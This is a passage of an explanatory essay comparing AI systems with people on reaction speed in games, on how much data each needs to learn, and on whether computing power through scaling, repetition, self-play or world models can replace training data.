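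In April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players, who had trained for more than ten years. It lost to both professionals it faced, even though it reacted eleven times faster than they did.

Dürr and colleagues conclude that Ace, despite its speed, won points by returning the ball consistently. Its winning shots were no faster than its other returns, whereas human players won points with shots that were faster than their average. Ace returned balls of up to 14 metres per second at least as reliably as people did, but its success rate dropped sharply above 16 metres per second, as theirs did. Its faster reactions did not prevent this drop, perhaps because the arm still had to reach the ball in time.

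Reaction time clearly decided some points. When a ball clipped the net and changed direction, Ace began to correct its stroke 49 milliseconds later, sooner than any person could have, and returned the ball. But net balls are rare and nobody can predict them well, so they are the kind of event where speed helps most.

Ace then improved quickly. Between February and April 2026 it won at least one match against seven of eight professionals, as told in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Some of those matches were internal tests without outside umpires, but the wins over Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world, and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano had them. The delay in locating the ball had fallen by less than two milliseconds. Over the same period, the team had:

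- trained larger networks on shots from matches with stronger players
- rewarded Ace for moving early to where it would have to hit the ball
- improved the physics in its simulator
- fitted stronger motors and made the arm lighter.

Ace's results improved a great deal while its reactions, already very fast, changed little, so its progress must have come mostly from better skill and a better body. Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, "it felt like it was already waiting there". An opponent can mistake good anticipation for fast reactions.

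### Action rates in StarCraft

StarCraft II players command dozens of units at once, so the number of orders they can give matters as much as their reaction time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches the company announced in January 2019. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds. Critics answered that these averages obscured its speed at decisive moments. In some battles, AlphaStar made more than 1,000 precise actions per minute, pulling damaged units out of danger on several sides at once. It could also see every visible part of the map without moving a camera. A later version that had to move the camera lost its one live match.

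*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that DeepMind tested under tighter conditions. This version saw the game through a camera view and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. Network and computing delays added about a tenth of a second between seeing and acting. It still ranked above 99.8% of players on the official ladder, so most of its strength did not depend on bursts of inhumanly fast actions.

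Vinyals and colleagues also tried different limits on a version of AlphaStar that only imitated human games, and found that the limit they chose did not reduce how often it won. This result is less informative than it sounds, because a program that has learned from people has learned to fight at human speed and may have no use for extra actions. Programs that practise without a limit can discover tactics that only work at 1,000 actions per minute, and the January matches suggest that some did.

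### Slowing the machines down

The best way to separate speed from skill is to delay a machine's view of the game until it reacts no faster than a person. Sony AI did this with Sophy, its driver for the racing game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) reports that Sophy normally responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an often-quoted 200 to 250 for professional athletes. Sony AI trained new versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and tested them in time trials on one track. All three beat the best human lap times.

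Sophy therefore did not need faster reactions to achieve superhuman driving on that track. It also changed its controls only 10 times per second, whereas the game let people change theirs 60 times. But a time trial has no opponents, and the car and track behave the same way on every lap. A driver who knows what will happen in the next quarter of a second loses little by seeing it late. The experiment is weaker evidence about wheel-to-wheel racing, where another car may brake unexpectedly.

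In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) tested agents with delayed vision against human players. The agents played capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag, using only the pixels on the screen and on maps that changed from game to game. Because the agents tagged opponents more quickly and accurately than people did, the researchers also trained versions that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents.

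This result is stronger evidence than the time trials because the opponents could act unpredictably. The delayed agents had to win by making better decisions about where to go, when to defend and when to follow a teammate. They had also played hundreds of thousands of training games, far more than any of their opponents, and a delay does not remove that advantage.

OpenAI made a similar change to OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. In 2018 it raised the system's reaction time from 80 milliseconds to 200 and saw no evidence of a change in how it played. OpenAI attributed the system's strength to teamwork and coordination more than to reflexes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions with similar delays. This evidence is weaker than DeepMind's because OpenAI also improved the system in other ways between those dates, but it supports the same conclusion.

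Fighting games gave a different result. Vlad Firoiu and colleagues had trained an agent for Super Smash Bros. Melee that beat professional players, but much of its success came from reacting within a few hundredths of a second. In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Tina Ju and Joshua Tenenbaum gave their agents human reaction times, and the performance of standard training methods quickly dropped. Each character can attack, dodge or jump at almost any moment, so a player who sees the game late responds to a position that has already changed.

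The team then added a second network that predicted the present state of the game from the delayed one. If the delayed state showed an opponent starting to jump, for example, the network could estimate where the opponent was now. With these predictions, the delayed agents again did well against professionals. People have to make similar predictions because they always perceive the world slightly late.

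Together these experiments suggest that a delay hurts a player less when the player can better predict what will happen during it. On an empty racetrack, the next 250 milliseconds are almost entirely predictable, and the delay did not slow Sophy enough to put it behind human drivers. In Melee, what happens in that time depends on the opponent's choices, and a machine without a good model of the game lost much of its skill. A table tennis ball that clips the net is harder still to predict, since even a perfect model of the opponent would not be enough to work out where the ball will go.

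Delaying a machine's input also leaves most of its computing advantage in place. The delayed agents could still do billions of arithmetic operations for each decision, and they never got tired. The delay removes the chance to win simply by acting first, but the machines could win without it in racing, capture the flag and probably Dota.

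## How much less data people need

Like the agents that won at capture the flag, most learned systems get far more practice or text than people do. The size of the difference depends on what counts as data and on what each learner already knew. Depending on the method of counting, a language model gets a million times as much data as a child, or less than the child.

### Words heard and tokens read

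In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 hours a day, that is about 12 million words a year and 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Converting the words to tokens would lower both ratios by about a quarter, which hardly matters for a gap this large.

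The gap was smaller a few years ago because developers trained models on less text. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated the range of language people are likely to get. Children who hear a lot of speech get about a million words a month, and those who hear the least get about 100,000. By age 20, a keen reader might reach 400 million words, compared with 30 million for someone who heard little and did not read. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about a trillion. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, put the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 for the best-read adults and up to 100,000 for children.

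He also pointed out that children who hear very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Most of the words other children hear therefore can't be essential to that kind of reasoning.

A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*. At 12 million words a year, that corresponds to about 1.1 trillion words. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, the time would be about 2.6 million years.

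All these figures compare how much data each learner received rather than how much it needed. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming that few 18-year-olds could. Its developers used trillions of tokens because text was cheap, without first checking whether a tenth as much would be enough. A fair comparison would choose a skill in advance and measure how much data each learner needs to acquire it.

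### Counting what children see

Children also see and touch the things that words refer to. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has already received far more data than a language model. He estimated that two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes per second, deliver about 1,150 terabytes over 16,000 waking hours. He put the training text of a large model at 20 terabytes, based on ten trillion tokens at two bytes each.

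His figure for each fibre was probably eight times too high, since recordings from guinea pigs' retinas suggest about ten bits per second, not ten bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth to the information instead of doubling it. Meanwhile, some open models now train on 40 trillion tokens. A token takes two bytes to store but carries only about four bits of information. With these changes, and with the child's age raised to 12, the comparison looks like this:

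| | LeCun's figures, age 4 | Revised figures, age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from both eyes | 160 million bits per second | 12 million bits per second |
| Waking time | 16,000 hours | 56,000 hours |
| Total visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text for one model | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 57 | 15 |

Measured in bits, the child still gets more data than the model. Patel counts in tokens instead, and estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood, which would mean models get hundreds or thousands of times more. The two counts differ mainly in how they treat repetition. A child who stares at a wall receives 12 million bits every second but learns almost nothing after the first glance. The count in bits is therefore an upper limit on what a child could learn from seeing, and nobody has a good estimate of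 how much of it is useful.

Patel also doubts that sensory data explain much, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Vision supplies most of the data that reaches the brain, so a person blind from birth gets only a small fraction of the usual amount. A deaf person who relies on signing and reading takes in far fewer than 200 million words. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a university degree and wrote books.

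This is strong evidence that people don't need huge volumes of sensory data, but it doesn't show that they could learn from text alone. Keller grasped what words were when her teacher held one of her hands under running water and spelled "water" into the other. A little experience of the right kind may teach more than years of passive watching. Lancaster University reports that Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues explain children's efficiency in a similar way. Children partly choose what they learn next by crawling towards new toys, pointing at what interests them and putting things in their mouths, whereas a language model in pretraining can't select its training data.

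### What evolution could have supplied

People who think the comparison is unfair often call evolution a kind of pretraining. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a new network starts with random parameters. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the results of such training. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

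The genome therefore can't specify the strength of each connection the way a file of trained parameters does. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that people do the learning during their lives. Curiosity could be one such goal. A reward for reaching unfamiliar situations takes little space to describe, and it has helped game-playing agents explore when points are rare.

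A short instruction can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, AlexNet reuses the same filters across the whole image, which takes only a few lines of code. The genome has room for many such instructions. It is too small to hold a large store of inherited facts, but its size doesn't limit how much data a well-designed learner can save.

People may need less data than machines because evolution gave them a prior that machines lack. If so, developers must still either find an equivalent prior or supply more data.

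### Games with the familiar cues removed

People also bring years of their own experience to a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps by making a simple game look unfamiliar. Players had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and reach a door, but nobody told them the goal. In the versions below, the team changed how the game looked but kept the rules and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people tried each version.

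| What players saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| A background that resembled platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| A similar background, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks that hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the object cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

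In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The team more than doubled the pay, but many other players still gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

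Dubey's team compared people with a machine on a smaller game in which a robot has to reach a princess. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones. A reinforcement-learning agent with a reward for curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases. The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people in the normal game, but only about 600 times as many in the disguised one.

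Some of that remaining factor must also come from prior knowledge. Players of the disguised game still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers turned the larger game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, each change alone raised the average time to about three minutes. They then built a version that combined all the visual disguises with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. People with no useful prior knowledge would evidently learn slowly, but no such people exist, so nobody has measured how slowly.

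The agent also had a prior, because its network was convolutional, like AlexNet, and tended to treat things that look alike in the same way. It took nearly twice as long when similar objects no longer looked similar. A prior can also mislead. When the team hid rewards around a simple game and put a princess in plain view, people walked straight to her and ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

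### Two hours of Atari

Agents have become much more efficient since 2018. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, used a benchmark called Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Their agent starts each game with random parameters, learns to predict how the game will respond and plans with those predictions. The benchmark compares its score with a person's:

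normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On Asterix, for example, random play scores 210, the human player 8,503 and the agent 61,810. The agent's normalised score is therefore 61,600 / 8,293, or about 7.4. Across all 26 games, the agent's median normalised score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, and it beat the human score in 15 games.

The human scores come from professional players, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) adds that the player got to know each game under the same limit as the agents. Practice time was therefore roughly equal, but the agent started with no knowledge, while the professional had a lifetime of experience with objects and probably with other games.

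The progress is clear in Frostbite, the game in which the system Brenden Lake and colleagues used as an example did badly after 924 hours of practice. Wang's agent reached a quarter of the human score in two hours, and another agent in the same comparison, BBF, reached more than half.

Despite its high averages, Wang's agent did very poorly in some games. In Private Eye, a detective game where points are rare, it scored 99.8 and the human scored 69,571. In Seaquest, it scored 1,974 against the human's 42,055. It scored nothing in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point only for reaching the other side. Someone who sees a chicken and a road can guess what to do, but an agent that starts with random moves rarely gets across, so it may have no success to learn from. Several other agents scored more than 20 in Freeway, close to the human's 29.6, but no agent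 in the comparison passed 900 in Private Eye.

Newer agents still have these weaknesses. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best agent scored about 1,200 on Alien and 292 on Amidar, two games in which the player has to explore a maze. Each score is about a sixth of the human score. Agents learn about as efficiently as people, or more so, when a game responds quickly to their actions, but they fall far behind when they have to know what is worth trying before they see any reward.

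### A childhood's worth of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests whether a model can learn language from as few words as a child hears. Researchers may train a model on at most 100 million words, which a child surrounded by talk hears in about eight years, or on 10 million in a smaller version of the challenge. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes the aims as partly practical, since training on trillions of words is very expensive.

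*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 32 models. Those with 100 million words could go through the text up to ten times. One test measures whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Some of the small models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from a childhood's worth of text, without needing trillions of words.

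Other abilities did not appear with so little text. All the models scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and did little better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. Raha Askari and colleagues found that such models were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for instance with an irrelevant reply. The models also could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the mechanism needed for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 20 times what a person gets by adulthood.

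The challenge also tested some popular explanations of how children learn so efficiently. In one part, a larger model gave feedback on what the small model wrote. In another, models learned from pictures with captions. Neither method generally did better than training on plain text. The most common approach was to order the text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changing the network or what it had to predict during training.

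These are weak tests of the explanations, because a program that grades stories is a poor substitute for a parent, and the models received images that another network had already processed. But they show that feedback and pictures don't automatically make up for missing text. Progress has also been uneven. The organisers retrained a winning design from the previous year as a baseline, and it still had the highest overall average with 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round, which keeps the same limits and adds Dutch and Chinese.

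### Learning from a child's own view

Video from cameras on children's heads more closely matches what a child experiences. In a 2024 experiment described in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of such video from one child, and it learned to connect some words with what they refer to. But the usual tests for such models are small, cover few words and often include words that aren't in the child's recordings.

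In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) studied how a network could learn about objects and movement without language. They used 868 hours of video from 34 children, about as much as one child sees in three months. The network received one complete frame and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. It could copy the appearance of things from the first frame, but had to work out what had moved from the few visible patches of the later one.

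The team then used the network to pick out objects without training it for that task. They took a picture of, for example, a cup on a table, shifted one small patch of the cup and had the network predict the rest of the scene. The network predicted that the whole cup would move and the table would stay where it was, which revealed the cup's outline.

With methods like this, the network came close to specialised systems that had learned from human labels. It correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time, and was nearly perfect on most simple questions about what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child performed about as well. Another version did too, although it trained on that child's video only once, in order of age and with only limited reshuffling, so repeated study of the same recordings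 can't explain its success.

The network learned substantially less from the same video when the team hid parts of both frames equally instead of showing the first one in full. That change to the training procedure takes only a few words to describe. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could similarly provide a compact set of learning procedures through the genome, leaving the content to experience.

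Their network doesn't learn what anything is called. It also works with only two frames at a time, so the team could not test it for object permanence, the understanding that a toy still exists after it disappears behind a sofa, which infants develop early. The team compared it with other computer systems rather than with babies, since few tests work for both. But a network can learn the abilities this one covers from no more video than a child gets.

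### Teaching people and models the same facts

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) tests how language models learn after pretraining by teaching them and people the same new facts. The facts came from an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, such as Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley and Roosevelt. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order. They judged whether each statement was true and were then told whether they were right.

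The models learned in two ways. In fine-tuning, a training program adjusts a model's parameters on new examples, and the model keeps what it learns. In learning from the prompt, or in-context learning, the examples are part of the text the model reads before it answers. The parameters don't change, so the model loses the information when the session ends unless someone saves it.

| Learner | Rounds needed to pass 90% on the statements taught | Performance on new questions |
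|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 86–90% correct over the whole test |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% over the whole test, and no better than guessing when the names were reversed |
| Models with examples in the prompt | 2 or fewer | Better than fine-tuned models, but below people |

Fine-tuning took 3.5 times as many rounds as people needed, a tiny gap compared with the 100,000-fold gap for words. Han and McClelland acknowledge that the 3.5 figure depends on the settings of the training program. The more important difference was that a fine-tuned model that had learned perfectly that Lincoln is better than Einstein did no better than chance when asked whether Einstein is better than Lincoln.

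People did well because many of them turned the separate statements into a single ranked list without being asked. Those who said they had done this scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest and answered faster. A Llama model did not make such a list from the statements, but it got almost everything right when the researchers put one in the prompt.

The experiment slightly overstates how well people do, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the statements well enough, while all the models passed. The models date from 2024, and current ones reason at much greater length before they answer, so they might well write out the ranking for themselves. That would help them use what is in the prompt, but wouldn't necessarily improve what they retain from fine-tuning.

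Learning from the prompt also explains how GPT-6 Astra could master unfamiliar ARC games in fewer actions than most people. It is the way models learn that comes closest to human speed, but it depends on pretraining, as the BabyLM results show. People learn quickly and keep what they learn. Models don't keep what they learn from a prompt, and what they learn in training lasts but generalises less well.

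### How much of the gap remains

Much of the evidence supports the view that the largest ratios come from unfair comparisons, such as comparing an educated person with a network that starts with random parameters, or a child who can see with a model that only reads. Most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fairer, as in fast-moving Atari games, basic grammar and the perception of objects. People who hold this view expect larger networks and learned world models to close much of the remaining gap, though these would need more computing power.

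The gap in general reasoning with language is harder to explain away. GPT-3 trained on about 2,500 tokens for every word a person hears or reads by adulthood, yet it reasoned less reliably than an educated adult. Later training methods have probably lowered the amount needed, but nobody has trained a model on 100 million words that comes close to adult abilities. Sensory data can't account for the whole difference, since people who are blind or deaf reason as well as anyone else. A reasonable guess is that people need 1,000 times less data than models to learn this kind of reasoning, though that could be off by a factor of ten either way.

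After pretraining, the gap for new skills depends on how the model learns them. A few examples in a prompt are often enough for a task that resembles something the model already knows. Making the skill permanent usually takes more repetition, and Han and McClelland's models could not reverse the facts they had learned. But their task had only eight statements, so we can't infer from it how many examples a model would need to learn a profession.

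## Whether computing power can replace data

If a language model needs around 1,000 times as much text as a person to learn general reasoning, its developer may eventually run out of text. Computing power is easier to add. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computing power. The simplest way to use the extra computing power is to train a larger network.

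### What a larger network saves

A scaling law can estimate how much text a larger network saves. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which DeepMind introduced its model Chinchilla. The team trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

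Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade network size against data. In the best mix, moving a little of the budget from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the parameter term 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula recommends about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens:

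L = 1.69 + 0.109 + 0.132 = 1.93

DeepMind's other estimates favoured a larger network, and Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Now suppose the developer could afford unlimited parameters. The parameter term would vanish, and the data term could rise from 0.132 to 0.241, or 1.82 times its old value, without raising the loss. Because the term depends on D to the power 0.28, the amount of data could fall by a factor of

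(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The network would need about 350 billion tokens instead of 3 trillion. This 8.5-fold reduction is the same for any budget, as long as the developer starts from the best mix.

Because of the same exponent, adding data lowers the loss slowly. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)). In the example, going from 3 trillion to 35 trillion tokens would lower the total loss only from 1.93 to 1.86.

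In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the first calculation, rounding the factor to ten, to answer people who expect models to learn like humans just by getting larger. He estimates that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, so a network 20 times larger would have one parameter per synapse. According to the formula, that would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

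His conclusion depends on how reliable the formula is. The exact constants matter little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula with both exponents at about 0.353, which changes the 8.5 and the 12 to about 7 each. Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the gap widened, and his conclusion extrapolates much further, to unlimited parameters.

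The calculation also assumes that the network sees each example once and that the text quality and training method stay the same. It therefore describes a limit on what developers can gain by enlarging a 2022-style network, but they can also use computing power in other ways.

### Learning more from the same text

One alternative is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes added less and less, and they can eventually do harm. Kim's team trained networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel estimates a person gets by adulthood. After too many passes, the networks started to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Enlarging the network from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters also made it worse, which should be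 impossible under the Chinchilla formula.

The team fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight then stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, larger networks always did better, and their loss followed a new formula, with N in billions of parameters:

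L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

This gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.47 for 1.4 billion and 3.43 for a network of unlimited size. The team then got below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of just three networks with 300 million parameters each. All three were trained on the same text, but with different random starting weights and with the text in a different order. Averaging probably helped because text contains several clues to what comes next, and each network learns to use only some of them.

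Kim and colleagues estimate that using larger networks in larger groups could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data, even if the standard method also had unlimited computing power. On mathematical text, a group trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens outperformed standard training on 73 billion. A single small network trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage, so most of the extra computing is needed only during training.

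These methods add no outside information, but improve models by using patterns in the text that ordinary training leaves unused. Nobody has shown that the 8.5-fold and 5.17-fold savings multiply. If they did, the total saving would be about 44-fold, which would still leave a gap of more than 20-fold between models and people if the estimate of 1,000 is right. But 44 is unlikely to be the limit, because researchers have had little reason to look for such methods while new text was plentiful.

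Choosing better text also helps, up to a point. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Newer collections let a model reach the same test scores with 12 times less computation, and newer methods with 3.7 times less. The models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large ones. Keeping only the best pages also means repeating them dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, messier collection.

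### Games that produce their own data

Self-play avoids the shortage of training data by letting a program make new examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go this way. The program was given the rules but no human games, and it started by playing at random.

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations. The moves that it explored most become an improved set of probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small weight-decay term, training reduces

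loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

For example, the network might give a move a probability of 10%, and the search might raise that to 60%. Training then moves the network's own probability towards 60%, so it rates the move more highly before any search. The next search starts from this improved network and finds better moves. Training also compares the network's predictions with z, the game's actual result, which helps correct its errors because misjudging a position doesn't help the program win.

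DeepMind later generalised the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, in a program called AlphaZero.

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version, 89–11 |
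| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Passed the champion program Elmo after 2 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | Passed the version that had defeated Lee after 30 hours |

AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess per second for nine hours. It would take about 240 people, each playing ten games a day for fifty years, to play as many. AlphaZero finished so quickly because 5,000 specialised chips were playing at once, and the same games would have taken about five years on a single chip. Fast hardware does what the claim about data and hardware requires here, because it turns computing time directly into training data.

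Silver's team also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting their moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Human games were therefore unnecessary for Go, and may have held the imitating network back.

AlphaZero learned inefficiently, needing far more games than any grandmaster plays. It succeeded because it could easily generate those games by playing against itself. This method also depends on random play sometimes producing a win. StarCraft is so complicated that DeepMind had AlphaStar imitate human games before it practised against itself.

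*An observation on self-play* describes a 2017 talk in which Sutskever suggested that self-play might work much more widely. When agents compete, each agent's opponents become its environment and get harder to beat as it improves, so it always has more to learn. The essay adds that self-play has produced superhuman players, but that their skills, unlike those of language models, have not been shown to carry over to other fields.

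In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the linguist Anna Rogers (2026) thinks games are a poor guide to language. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods relying on computation have repeatedly beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Rogers answers that a program can get information about a game without people, whereas a language model has to get its facts from them. For example, a chess program can produce new games to learn from by playing against itself, but a language model can't find out a patient's symptoms by talking to itself.

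### Whether computation can create information

A more general objection is that computation cannot create information at all. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and AlphaZero's training program is short. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, the result of running a program f on data x is hardly more complex than the two together:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

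Apart from the random numbers used in training, AlphaZero's millions of parameters therefore contain little more information than the rules and the training program. A similar result in Claude Shannon's information theory, the data processing inequality, is that processing a message can't add information about its source. It seems to follow that a model can gain nothing from examples that another program generated.

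Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules alone, so it would learn nothing from the games. A real learner has limited time and can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. For example, the product of two 300-digit prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows how to recover them from it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Someone who knows the product and is then told the primes learns something useful, though an observer with unlimited computing power would not.

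The team's new measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A data set can be compressed into two parts, a model that captures its patterns and a list of everything the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes the two parts shortest in total, among the models the learner has time to run. The length of the list that goes with that model is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data is just noise to this learner.

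A page of random passwords has a great deal of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. The same word repeated a thousand times has little of either. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, gives an observer more to learn. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer who could run the rules forever would not need the concept of a glider, but a limited observer needs it to make the best predictions. The limited observer can therefore learn more structure than the rules seem to contain.

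This answers the objection in principle, and AlphaZero was already a counterexample in practice. But generated data isn't always useful. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. Computation can also only derive what follows from information the learner already has. For example, a learner given only the rules of chess could in principle compute the best move in any position, but not who won the 1972 world championship.

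### Practising in an imagined world

Most activities have no complete rulebook. For these, a developer can train a network, called a world model, to predict what happens after each action, and then let an agent practise using its predictions. The most efficient Atari agents use a world model, though they also keep playing the real game.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game. The task takes a sequence of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, starting with chopping wood and making tools. The team used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to train a world model that predicts the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the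 world model, with rewards for completing each step.

In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. This one also did better than an OpenAI agent that had learned from about 100 times as much video. Practice in imagination had therefore replaced a large amount of data, although 0.7% is poor when an experienced player can find diamonds in about 20 minutes.

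The new information in Dreamer 4 comes from the recordings. Practice inside the world model lets the agent combine what different players did, such as one player's way of finding iron and another's way of digging safely. But if no player ever fell into lava, the world model may predict its effects wrongly. The agent may then learn to walk through it, and more practice would only strengthen the mistake. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because its simulator is the actual game.

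### Text written by models

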